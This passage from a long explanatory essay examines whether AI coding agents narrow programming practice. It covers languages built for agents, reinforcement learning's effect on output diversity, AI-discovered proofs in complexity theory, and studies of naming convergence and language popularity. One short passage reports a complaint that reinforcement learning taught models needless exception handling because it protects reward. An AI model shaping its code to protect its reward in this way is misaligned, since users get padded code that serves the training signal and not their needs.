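Agents could also make having few libraries less of a disadvantage. Valim thinks small communities may catch up faster, because agents are good at reimplementing known algorithms and moving existing libraries from one language to another. But people cooperate on shared libraries partly because building one alone is a lot of work, and he sees a risk that fewer will do so if an agent can write just what each of them needs. A new language could then gain code but not much of a community. The rise of custom code in Amplifying's tests suggests that it is already replacing some shared tools.

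### Languages made for agents

Some designers have begun to build languages with agents in mind. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) introduces one based on literate programming, Donald Knuth's idea that a program should be an explanation for human readers with the code embedded in it. The language keeps the explanation, code and checks together in one file. The reasoning is that an agent's output depends heavily on its context, and that well-written prose can convey the ideas behind a program. The paper's example programs and projects show that the language can be used, but not that people are adopting it.

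Cotton's own Web Pipe is an experimental language for web applications. A single command, `webpipe init --codex`, creates a file of instructions for agents on how to use the language, though it was not made only for them. Cotton reports that OpenAI's Codex has often built demonstration applications from one prompt with only this file as guidance. He calls the comparison "a bit unfair" to other new languages, because Web Pipe programs contain pieces of JavaScript, SQL and other languages that models already know.

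That advantage could shape what new languages look like. Sharma and Chopra found that solved examples raised accuracy in their odd languages by less than one percentage point on average. They contrast this with an earlier study of Pyth, a compact language derived from Python, in which examples raised accuracy from 17 to 31 per cent. If models learn a language more easily when it resembles a familiar one, designers have a reason to borrow familiar syntax and keep their new ideas for other parts of the language.

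Valim thinks a language "for coding agents" that concentrates on syntax is built around limitations that will soon disappear, and he would advise against designing one. He has used agents to write JavaScript, Elixir, Rust and Lean, and differences in syntax that seem enormous to him appear to matter much less to them. He expects languages to compete on their guarantees instead. If a language offered a useful guarantee that Python lacks, people would have a reason to ask for the language by name, even if no agent suggested it.

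## Can models find methods that people did not write first?

Agents can learn a new language from its documentation, but people designed the language and wrote the documentation. On one view, this dependence is permanent, and a model trained on human code can improve only as people advance the theory and invent new languages and patterns. The opposing view is that developers now also train models by trial and error, which rewards whatever works, so the models' methods can differ from human ones, as they did in games.

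AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned first by imitating human play and then by reinforcement learning. People on both sides of the debate cite it, but often describe it as the product of only one of these stages. Vinyals and colleagues (2019) first trained it to imitate about 971,000 recorded human games, which placed it above 84 per cent of players. It then played against versions of itself, with a reward for winning, and rose above 99.8 per cent. Throughout this second stage, a penalty kept its play close to that of the human-trained version. Versions trained without human games were far weaker.

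AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, is a better example of learning without imitating people. It received the rules of Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) but no human games. It started with random moves, learned by playing against itself, and beat the strongest existing programs in all three games.

AlphaZero's method is hard to apply to code. In chess, even a game of random moves ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so the model has a result to learn from. But random tokens almost never form a working program. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of just 20. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that training therefore has to start from a model that already writes plausible text. That model's habits then limit what it tries during training.

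### How trial and error changes the odds

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works as it did in the Fortran experiments. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes attempts with a reward above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it does not.

Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as in preference tuning. The best possible result then has the form given earlier, in which each program's old probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. Dividing this formula for one program by the same formula for another gives

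new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

If both programs pass the tests, the difference is 0, the exponential is 1, and the odds between them do not change at all.

Suppose a model writes a familiar correct program with probability 0.50, an unfamiliar correct one with probability 0.01, and a wrong one with probability 0.49. The table shows the best possible result for three penalty weights.

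| | Familiar and correct | Unfamiliar and correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 49% |
| β = 1 | 72.4% | 1.4% | 26.1% |
| β = 0.5 | 86.8% | 1.7% | 11.5% |
| β = 0.1 | 98.0% | 2.0% | under 0.01% |

The unfamiliar program's share can nearly double, because both correct programs gain share when wrong ones are removed. But the familiar program remains 50 times as likely in every row. Passing tests therefore makes the model more reliable without making it more likely to use the unfamiliar method instead of the familiar one.

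A reward that also depends on speed can change this. If the unfamiliar program is faster and earns 1.2 instead of 1, then with β at 0.1 its odds improve by a factor of e², from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 7. With β at 0.05, the factor is e⁴, or about 55, and the unfamiliar program becomes slightly more likely than the familiar one. The two are equally likely when the extra reward is β × ln 50, or about 3.9β, so a weaker penalty means a smaller speed reward is enough.

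A reward for short code would favour some newer idioms, since `for i := range n` is shorter than the loop it replaces and `slices.Contains` replaces five lines with one. A reward for speed would do little to favour the newer loop, because it does the same work as the old one. Whether training moves a model off an old idiom therefore depends on the new one being better at something the reward measures.

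Without the penalty, every mixture of correct programs earns the same full reward, so the goal no longer determines the odds between them. They depend on the path that training takes. In the simplest version, the network has one adjustable score per program, and each small step changes the score in proportion to

probability × (reward − average reward)

The familiar program's score initially rises 50 times as fast as the unfamiliar one's, because the model writes it 50 times as often and so it is rewarded more often. If each of the three outcomes in the table has a single score, the odds favouring the familiar program over the other correct one start at 50 to 1. They reach about 145 to 1 when 90 per cent of attempts pass and about 480 to 1 when 99 per cent pass.

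Chance puts rare programs at a further disadvantage. In a group of eight attempts, a program with a probability of 0.01 fails to appear 92 per cent of the time, and training cannot reward a program the model never wrote. In real networks, training on one program also affects others, so the odds may widen much less than in this calculation. The RL-Zero version of Olmo 3 kept 93 per cent of its diversity through this kind of training.

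### New abilities or better odds?

Yue and colleagues tested whether this training lets a model solve problems that it could not solve before. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5 per cent of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5 per cent, but its pass@256 is almost 100 per cent, because it is nearly certain to solve each problem at least once in 256 attempts. If training makes it solve one problem every time and the other never, its pass@1 rises to 50 per cent and its pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

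A milder version of this happened when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. They used no penalty and sampled eight attempts per problem.

| Training steps | Training problems, one attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
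| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The training greatly improved results on single attempts but slightly narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Some other training algorithms left that range unchanged or widened it very slightly. Larger models showed a similar pattern. On Minerva, another set of mathematics problems, the share that a model with 32 billion parameters solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points lower after the training than before it.

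Lucky guesses could inflate such numbers in mathematics, where only the final answer counts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one test, the untrained model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. Guessing matters much less in programming, where a solution has to pass every test. The researchers also compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training on 12,000 programming problems. Of the about 50 test problems the paper lists individually, the original model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 20, losing four and gaining one.

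The researchers also checked whether the trained model's reasoning was new in form. They measured the probability that the original model assigned to the trained model's answers. These answers were highly probable, like those the original model tended to write. The check used only two problems.

Adding a weak penalty (β = 0.001) gave similar results on single attempts but much lower ones over 128 attempts. This is surprising, since the penalty is supposed to keep the model close to its more varied starting point. At least in these runs, it did not reliably preserve variety.

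*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts much of this diagnosis but argues that the limit can move. Standard training gets no signal from problems the model never solves, which are the ones that need new reasoning. A curriculum orders problems by difficulty, so the model can first learn to solve easier ones that need some of the same steps. It may then solve harder problems often enough for training to reinforce those solutions. The paper counts an ability as new only if the trained model can solve problems that the original model could not solve in the same large number of attempts.

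Part of the dispute is about what "new" means. A language model gives some probability to every sequence of tokens, so an ability can be new only in the sense that it was previously too unlikely to appear. The small model that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained in Fortran could already write a working program before that training, though very rarely. Yue and colleagues could describe the improvement as a higher chance of success, but for a programmer who asks only once, the ability is effectively new.

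Yue and colleagues studied models with at most 32 billion parameters, which wrote each answer without feedback from a compiler or tests. They suggest that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment could take models further. Their results are good evidence that a model can pass tests and still keep the habits it started with, but much weaker evidence about large agents that run experiments and build on the results.

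Trial and error may also introduce habits of its own. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained that models had come to guard too much against exceptions, the signals a program raises when something goes wrong, and blamed their reinforcement learning. His explanation is plausible, because an unhandled exception stops a program and loses the whole reward, while needless error handling does not reduce the reward unless length counts. Training also raises the probability of every token in a successful program, including those that did not contribute to the success. The rise in custom code in Amplifying's tests could have a similar cause.

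Complaints like this need to be checked by measurement. Olmo 3's developers publish every stage of its training, so researchers could count the error handlers in the programs it writes before and after reinforcement learning. If the count jumped on tasks where errors cannot occur, reinforcement learning would be the likely cause.

### Search that keeps what works

Training changes how likely a model is to solve later problems. A search can instead try many solutions to a single problem and keep the best. *Faster Sorting Algorithms Discovered Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz et al., 2023) describes how AlphaDev, a DeepMind system based on AlphaZero, did this for short sorting routines. AlphaDev started with an empty program and no human examples, added one machine instruction at a time, and was rewarded for correctness and speed. Its routine for sorting three numbers needed 17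 instructions, one fewer than the human benchmark, and its routine for five needed 42 instead of 46.

One saving came from a shortcut that people could easily have understood but had not used in routines that programs run constantly. The usual routine found the smallest of the values A, B and C, although an earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C, so comparing A with B was enough. A search that rewards speed does not favour a version for being the usual one.

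AlphaDev worked on programs of a few dozen instructions, which are short enough for a system to build from scratch. AlphaEvolve (Novikov et al., 2025) handles longer programs by starting with a language model. The model uses its knowledge of human code to propose plausible changes to existing code, an automatic scorer runs each version, and the best-scoring versions go into the prompts for the next round.

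Keeping partial successes lets a search reach programs that a model would almost never write in one attempt. Suppose a better program needs ten separate improvements, each with a 1 per cent chance of appearing in an attempt. The chance of all ten appearing at once is 1 in 10²⁰. If each improvement raises the score by itself, a search that saves them needs about 100 attempts for each, or 1,000 in all. This only works when the score reflects partial progress, so a method whose early steps lower the score remains hard to find.

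AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying the best-known classical method twice takes 49, and nobody had improved on that for this case since 1969. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the computing resources in Google's data centres.

### A new exponent for matrix multiplication

These were improvements to particular programs. In 2026 AI systems also settled questions about what any algorithm can do. These results are more relevant to the claim that models depend on people to advance the theory.

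Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on large matrices if they are split into four blocks, and each block into four again, and it then takes about n^2.81 operations (2.81 is log₂ 7). The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that methods can reach or get arbitrarily close to.

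By 2026 people had lowered the bound to 2.371177. The later records came from refining one approach, the laser method, which started from an identity published in 1990. In October OpenAI published a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, calls the proof's approach, which started from polynomial multiplication, completely different.

Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned the central idea into an explicit algorithm. Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial A by each of the polynomials P₁ to P₍c+1₎, using only c multiplications. First we form the c differences

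Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁

and multiply each by A. We then shift the results by increasing powers of z and add them. Nearly everything cancels, leaving only

AP₁ − zᶜAP₍c+1₎

If c is large enough, the two remaining products do not overlap, so we can read off AP₁ and work out the others one after another.

This gives c + 1 products for c multiplications, but each difference is one coefficient longer than the original polynomials, which cancels the benefit. The improvement comes from the stretch of zeros between the two remaining products. The middle part of one more product fits there without lengthening the inputs, so c multiplications now give c + 2 useful outputs. A small algebraic marker keeps the extra product separate, and a standard technique removes the marker at the end.

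Pass then repeats the trick in many variables and converts the result into matrix multiplication. For each c, the method reaches any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

The term 2/c is the gain in outputs, and the term 3/(c − 1) reflects the growth of the polynomials. When c is 10, the formula gives about 2.367, already below the old record. When c is 100, it gives 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of logarithms approaches 3/2, so the result approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because it would be worth using only for absurdly large matrices.

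Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, traced the origins of the ideas in 38 groups of OpenAI's October papers. The matrix proof uses a theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s, along with other known tools. Its argument also follows a template from a 2026 paper by Alman and Li, which it does not cite. But Xie found no earlier work that combined these tools in the same way or used them to obtain such a bound, so the proof was new mostly in how it combined them.

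In November OpenAI proved that no algorithm can multiply n × n matrices with an exponent below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that earlier lower bounds had shown only that the work must exceed a constant multiple of n², such as 2.5n², which is compatible with an exponent of 2. The new proof supposes that a faster method exists and uses it to compress certain networks of simple operations that test whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating the compression would make the networks smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the faster method cannot exist. The group Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-checkable proof and confirmed it with two different checkers (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

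This result is harder to explain as repetition of the training corpus, because a system that only reproduced prevailing opinion would have given the wrong answer. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls that colleagues had often been extremely confident the exponent was 2. He had not expected a proof of anything higher to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in the field.

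The same post reports another OpenAI result, on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard fast method, used since the 1960s, needs about N log N operations for a signal of N samples. The new result lowers this to roughly N times the square root of log N, which OpenAI proved is the minimum for the type of circuit it considered. Programmers' long use of the standard method was therefore not evidence that it was the best possible.

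### A new code for Unique Games

Unique Games is a puzzle in which each constraint links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If all the constraints can be satisfied together, the puzzle is easy to solve, because we can guess one value and follow the links. The Unique Games Conjecture was that, when the variables have enough possible values, telling a puzzle in which 99 per cent of constraints can be satisfied together from one in which at most 1 per cent can is as hard as the hardest problems in NP. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls the conjecture an iconic question in the study of how hard problems are to solve.

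OpenAI proved the conjecture in October. Proofs of this kind depend on a code, a redundant way of writing each value so that a small random test is likely to expose an inconsistent answer. Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof uses "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" rather than either of the two codes she named as the familiar options. She still suspects a more natural proof exists.

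According to Xie, the new code places each value inside a larger space and uses a non-linear rule to recover it. Random noise rarely changes the value recovered from a proper answer, but it exposes a wide class of improper answers. The proof could therefore use an existing theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra unchanged. In 2018 Barak, Kothari and Steurer proposed a more complicated test for the same purpose, but could not combine such tests as the proof required. The new proof keeps the simpler test and changes the noise.

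Xie found no earlier construction like this one, so it was more than a new combination of known parts. The summary of the model's reasoning shows that Unique Games arose as a subgoal while the model was working on another question.

Xie also classes the method behind OpenAI's proof that L = BPL as new. This equality means that random choices add no power to a computation with very little memory. A familiar strategy is to replace true randomness with the output of a generator that imitates it. OpenAI's proof used no such generator. It rewrote the computation so that no single step had much influence, then estimated the result and corrected the error exactly.

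Across the 38 groups, proofs repeatedly applied an established theorem in a setting where Xie found no earlier use of it. For instance, one proof applied Mark Braverman's 2009 theorem about simple circuits to a question in number theory. Xie found no new foundational theory on the scale of the largest in modern mathematics. These judgements are provisional because they rest on AI readings of the papers and literature searches that varied in depth. Quanta Magazine similarly describes an earlier result, from May 2026, in which an OpenAI model used ideas from a distant field to disprove Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points.

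People contributed very different amounts to these discoveries. For *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), Turturean chose the problem and built a system in which copies of an unreleased Anthropic model looked up existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined and tested them, and supervised one another. In *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (2026), AI produced the overwhelming majority of the new ideas, but a team in Hong Kong supplied the overall strategy by reducing the conjecture to an optimisation problem with 14 variables.

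The claim that models can improve only as people advance the theory is therefore false, but a weaker version holds, because the proofs relied heavily on theorems that people had already proved. We cannot tell how much of the novelty came from training and how much from extensive search, because the laboratories have not published enough about either. Even a model that had gained no new abilities in Yue and colleagues' sense could make discoveries if it tried enough combinations and had a reliable way to check which ones worked.

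### Algorithms and conventions

Much of programming practice consists of conventions, such as idioms and ways of naming things, which are useful largely because other people recognise them. An algorithm that uses fewer instructions is better even if only one program contains it, so a test suite can measure the benefit by running that program. The benefit of a convention depends on what other programmers do, which a test suite cannot measure.

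Engineers added AlphaDev's sorting routines to a widely used C++ library, so programmers got faster sorting without changing how they call it. The shorter Go loop needed a change to the language, and it becomes the normal way to write a loop only as people and models start using it. If a model invented an equally good loop, existing compilers would reject it. If it invented a new naming scheme, the code would run but look odd to readers, and by the equal-reward calculation, passing tests would not make the scheme more common.

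A model that writes code for millions of people could spread a convention quickly if its developer trained it to do so. Code can pass ordinary tests whichever convention it follows, so the developer would have to choose one and reward it deliberately, as the Go team does when it pairs a new idiom with a moderniser.

A theorem is true whether or not anyone likes the proof, but the proof's method enters common practice only when others use it. OpenAI's system supplied the construction behind the 9/4 upper bound for matrix multiplication, and other researchers took up the method within weeks. Pass named the construction's general form "polynomial packing". *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended the bound to every number system in which division works, treated rectangular matrices, and showed that the same ingredients could not give a lower exponent.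 *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) reworked the argument using an older measure from the field and identified the step that separates overlapping blocks as a central ingredient. By December, *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) cited several more papers that explained or extended the method.

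## Has programming become more uniform since AI assistants spread?

If models keep steering programmers towards familiar code, the names, idioms, libraries or languages in the code they publish should vary less than they would have without AI. But nobody can observe what programmers would have written without AI, and variety can fall for other reasons. For example, style guides and automatic formatting tools were making code more alike long before language models.

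Comparing code from before and after 2022 also means comparing different people and projects. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that GitHub recorded 34.3 billion commits (saved sets of changes) in the year to September 2026, up from 12.9 billion the year before. Agents drafted more than 40 per cent of the pull requests opened that September, up from 17 per cent in March, and GitHub treats this as a minimum because it cannot detect every agent. Among projects created in 2026, those with a configuration file for agents averaged eight times as many commits as those without. A random sample of recent commits therefore contains a lot of work by agents, much of it from a small share of projects.

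Adding agent-written projects can make code look more uniform even if human programmers change nothing. Suppose human projects split evenly between two naming conventions, so that two projects picked at random differ half the time. If an equal number of agent-written projects are added, and 90 per cent of them use the first convention, its overall share rises to 70 per cent and two random projects differ only 42 per cent of the time. Later models would still learn from this more uniform mixture.

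Counts can also make programming look more varied than it is, because the number of different libraries in use tends to rise with the amount of code, even if most programs rely on the same few. Experiments that give only some programmers an assistant avoid most of these problems, but they are small, and even people who work without an assistant now read code that others wrote with one.

### Names chosen with Copilot

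Lee, Sarkar and Blackwell (2024), in *Predictability of identifier naming with Copilot*, ran an experiment of this kind with GitHub Copilot, an early AI tool. They used it to suggest the next few lines while a person typed. Twelve computer science undergraduates at Cambridge wrote Java interfaces, which list the operations that a kind of object offers without implementing them, so most of the work was choosing names. The three tasks were a pipeline for processing data, a game with characters moving around a grid, and a system for managing user settings. The researchers described the tasks in a wordy, indirect way so that the students could not just copy names from the descriptions.

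Each student did one task with Copilot on, one with suggestions visible but no shortcut for accepting them, and one with Copilot off. Four students did each task under each condition. The researchers calculated the entropy of the names that each group of four gave to the same part of the program. For the part that reads and writes data, all four students with Copilot on chose `DataSource`, which gives an entropy of 0 bits. The four with Copilot off chose `Datum`, `GetAndSet`, `Manipulator` and `QueryData`, which gives 2 bits, the maximum for four people.

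Averaged over everything the students named, entropy was 1.04 bits lower with Copilot on than with it off (95 per cent confidence interval 0.81 to 1.19), as if the students were picking from about half as many names. When students could see the suggestions but had to type them out, entropy was still 0.90 bits lower than with Copilot off, so saving keystrokes explains little of the effect.

Without Copilot, students replaced the first name they typed 26 per cent of the time. With Copilot fully on, they replaced its suggestion only 11 per cent of the time. Three students said they could have improved on the suggestions but that it wasn't worth the effort. One of the researchers judged the names informally and found fewer very good and very bad ones with Copilot. Most students with Copilot called a character that moves one square at a time `Movable`, which is adequate. Names chosen without it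 ranged from `Move`, which sounds like an action, to `TakesSingleStep`, which also specifies how far the character goes.

This is direct evidence of narrowing, but the set-up made it easy for the students to agree. The researchers controlled which files were open so that everyone saw the same first suggestions, whereas programmers on different projects would often see different ones. But the 2-bit limit may have hidden part of the effect, because more than 90 per cent of the things named without Copilot already scored above 1.5. The result transfers poorly to coding agents, since a programmer who uses an agent may never choose the name.

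### Names in public code

Models have recognisable naming habits. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared contest solutions that people wrote before 2020 with language models' solutions to the same problems. The models tended to use longer names and more snake_case, a style that joins words with underscores, as in `max_length`. Contest code probably exaggerates the difference in name length, because people working under time pressure have good reason to use short names.

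The researchers then looked for the same habits in 22,074 GitHub projects linked to research papers from 2020 to 2025. In Python, the share of function names in snake_case rose from 40.7 per cent in early 2023 to 49.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Names also grew longer, and `max_length` appeared in more projects. Code in C and C++ showed fewer clear trends. All the models wrote Python with more branches than the human solutions, but the GitHub code showed no clear trend in complexity.

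Xu and colleagues say this may be the first large-scale evidence that language models affect real programming style, but acknowledge that some of the trends began before the models spread. Python's official style guide has recommended snake_case for function names for many years. Part of the rise may also come from how the researchers classified names. They counted a one-word name such as `train` as lowercase and `train_model` as snake_case, so the share of snake_case rises when names get longer. A change of style also doesn't necessarily reduce variety. If there were only two styles, a rise in one style's share from 41 to 50 per cent would make names slightly more varied.

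In *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, Tamura and Tsugawa (2026) measured variety directly. They sampled GitHub projects in six languages, mostly from 2015 to September 2025, taking up to 2,000 for each language and month of creation. They described each project with 27 numbers, such as the average length of its function names and the share of its variables in snake_case. They then treated these numbers as coordinates and measured variety as the average distance between two projects created in the same quarter.

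In Python, this distance changed little for years and then fell by about 20 per cent between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. It also fell among the newest projects in the other five languages, though only slightly in Rust. The timing in Python is what one would expect if AI were the cause, but naming can also converge without AI. Names in JavaScript became more alike in the years after 2015, before these assistants existed, and then more varied again around the early 2020s.

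Tamura and Tsugawa also compared projects created in September 2025 according to whether any commit message mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot or DeepSeek. The table shows how many function names followed the pattern already most common in each language. In camelCase, a capital letter marks the start of each word after the first, as in `maxLength`.

| Language | Common pattern | Projects mentioning an AI tool | Other projects |
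|---|---|---|---|
| Python | snake_case | 80.2% | 73.2% |
| Rust | snake_case | 77.9% | 66.0% |
| TypeScript | camelCase | 74.4% | 60.9% |
| JavaScript | camelCase | 84.0% | 81.0% |
| Java | camelCase | 85.6% | 77.8% |
| Go | camelCase | 93.8% | 88.6% |

The projects that mentioned AI leaned further towards their own language's usual style, and no single style spread across all six languages. This is consistent with models having learned each language's conventions. Function names in these projects were also longer (for Python, 16.0 characters against 13.7) and contained more words. One-word names such as `load` count towards neither naming pattern, so the longer names account for some of the difference in style.

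Only 4 per cent of the Python projects and 0.8 per cent of the Java projects mentioned an AI tool. If AI caused most of the fall in variety, most of its influence must have come through projects that did not mention it. That is possible, since many people use an assistant without recording it. The researchers also analysed each project as it stood when they downloaded it, so older projects had had more time to change, which could explain some of the apparent trend. They do not claim that AI caused the convergence, but theirs is the clearest large-scale evidence that code has become less varied.

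Groups of programmers have kept some of their local habits. Tamura and Tsugawa built a network of nine million programmers, linking those who had contributed to the same project. In every language except Rust, projects whose owners were close in this network had more similar names than projects whose owners were far apart, even among the newest and most uniform projects. One reason may be that models adapt to the code around them. When Xu and colleagues gave models a human solution to revise, the result was much closer to that solution than code the models wrote from scratch. In Python, similarity was 0.50 to 0.85 for revisions and 0.21 to 0.27 for fresh solutions, where 1 means identical wording. The low scores for fresh solutions are partly to be expected, because two people working separately would also write different code.

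Prose has changed in similar ways. Tamura and Tsugawa cite a study in which Kobak and colleagues found sharp rises in words such as "delve" in biomedical abstracts during the spread of AI-assisted writing. A sudden rise in the use of a word is easier to trace to chatbots than a rise in snake_case, which style guides had long recommended, but it isn't in itself a loss of variety. Tamura and Tsugawa also cite Doshi and Hauser, who measured variety and found that access to a model's suggestions led people to write pieces that readers rated more highly but that were more alike. Lee and colleagues adapted their naming experiment from an earlier study by Arnold and colleagues, in which people wrote more predictable image captions when they had predictive text.

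### Do programmers try more libraries?

Names can converge while programmers vary more in other ways. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, studied 80 million commits to Python projects by 200,000 programmers, including the libraries they used. To find AI-written code, the researchers trained a classifier on pairs of functions, one written by a person and the other by AI. To produce the AI function, one model described the human function in English and a second model wrote a new function from the description. Given one human and one AI function, the classifier gave the AI function the higher score about 96 per cent of the time, so the two styles must differ a good deal. However, a programmer who had picked up the models' style would also look like an AI user.

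By the end of 2024, the classifier attributed about 30 per cent of new Python functions by programmers in the United States to AI. Daniotti and colleagues then compared each programmer's work in quarters with more and less AI use, allowing for trends that affected everyone. At 30 per cent AI use, programmers took up 2.2 per cent more new libraries and 3.5 per cent more new combinations of libraries than they would have without AI. The researchers take this as a sign that AI helps people move into new kinds of programming.

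Programmers could become less varied as a group even if each one explores more. If ten programmers who each use different libraries all add NumPy, each has a wider range than before, but any two of them now have a library in common. Daniotti and colleagues partly address this by counting libraries and combinations that were new to everyone in their data. These also became more likely with AI use, so the programmers were not all adding the same popular library.

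The increase in new libraries may not reflect more experiment, because the same programmers also made 2.4 per cent more commits. People who write more code usually need more libraries, and the increase in new libraries was no larger than the increase in commits. It is also uncertain whether AI caused the increase, since someone starting an unfamiliar kind of project may both turn to AI for help and need new libraries. The final version of *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, uses a smaller set of commits and puts the American share at 29 per cent and the increase in output at 3.6 per cent. It finds that the benefits seem to go to experienced programmers. Both versions mainly reflect the assistants of 2024 and earlier, before coding agents were common.

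Some programmers report that AI makes it easier to try new things. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 people at one technology company, which opened in May 2025. Of these, 42 said AI assistants had changed how they developed software, and one change they described was trying new technologies and languages with less effort. The paper does not say how many gave that answer, so it could have been most of the 42 or only a few. Several participants had started using an assistant partly to learn an unfamiliar language or package.

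The participants' requests suggest that an assistant made it easier to move into an unfamiliar language mainly when the model already handled that language well. They wanted better support for less popular languages, such as Perl, Shell, Apex and OPL, and more up-to-date coverage of libraries and frameworks. A few worked in languages that their assistant did not support at all.

Trying something new isn't the most common use of AI either. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 per cent of those who develop with AI said they used it to generate code in areas they already knew. Over 30,000 people took the survey, far more than at the one company, but they chose to take part and may differ from programmers in general. The two surveys are compatible, since a tool that people use mostly for routine work can still make the occasional experiment easier.

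### The rise of TypeScript

The ranking of languages has changed a little since assistants spread. In August 2025, TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type annotations and a type checker, became the language with the most contributors on GitHub. Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub’s #1 Programming Language in 2025* (2025) reports 2.63 million contributors, about 42,000 more than Python. It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* gives the growth rates needed to calculate the earlier totals.

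| Language | Contributors, 2024 (calculated) | Contributors, 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 1.58 million | 2.63 million | 67% |
| Python | 1.74 million | 2.59 million | 49% |
| JavaScript | 1.72 million | 2.15 million | 25% |

GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* presents this as proof that AI is changing which technologies programmers choose. According to GitHub, programmers come to associate certain technologies with convenience, and these associations influence what they use and learn next. GitHub sells Copilot, so it has an interest in showing that AI matters this much.

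Seemann and Valim's argument that type checking suits agent-written code makes GitHub's explanation somewhat more plausible. But TypeScript was already growing quickly, and popular web frameworks such as Next.js and Angular set up new projects in it by default. The three languages were also so close in 2024 that a moderate difference in growth was enough to change their order.

Models' default choices alone don't easily explain the change. Twist and colleagues found that models mostly default to Python, so if those defaults had decided what people used, Python should have gained most. But GitHub's ranking counts people, so someone who publishes a thousand agent-written changes counts the same as someone who publishes one. The ranking could therefore miss a large shift in how much code is written in each language.

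Stack Overflow's figures for 2026 show the top ten languages mostly unchanged, with JavaScript used by 62 per cent of respondents and Python by 58 per cent, while Rust, which has a strict type system, rose to 12th. The TIOBE Index, which ranks languages partly by the number of skilled engineers and courses, also had a largely stable top ten in October 2026, according to Slashdot's *Programming Language Popularity Increases for R, Julia, and Rust (but Not Go)* (2026). R overtook SQL, and Julia returned to the top 20. R and Julia do not require programmers to declare types, while Go, which checks types in advance, did not gain, so typed languages have not advanced as a group.

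These rankings do not show that AI has narrowed the range of languages. Leading languages usually change places slowly, so the top ten could be stable without any influence from AI. Six languages accounted for nearly 80 per cent of GitHub's new projects in the 2025 report, which is a high concentration, but one year's figure cannot show whether it is increasing.

### Is React's lead fixed?

React, a library for building the visible part of web applications, is the usual example of a technology that AI has locked in. Paul Kinlan, who works on Google's Chrome browser, gave the name "Dead Framework Theory" to the argument that React's lead is now locked in because models choose it by default. If this is right, React's share should hold steady or rise, and newer rivals should struggle to gain users.

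JetBrains has repeatedly asked programmers who use Django, a Python framework for websites, which JavaScript frameworks they use with it. They could name several.

| Framework | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| React | 37% | 36% | 35% | 32% | 38% |
| htmx | 5% | 16% | 23% | 24% | 34% |
| jQuery | 37% | 32% | 31% | 26% | 23% |
| Vue | 28% | 25% | 19% | 17% | 17% |
| Alpine.js | 3% | 6% | 10% | 14% | 14% |

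React's share slowly declined until 2025 and then rose by six points in 2026, while coding agents were spreading. That alone would support Kinlan's argument, but htmx, a much newer library, gained ten points in the same year and is now only four points behind React. Most of Vue's decline came before 2023, too early for coding agents to have caused it.

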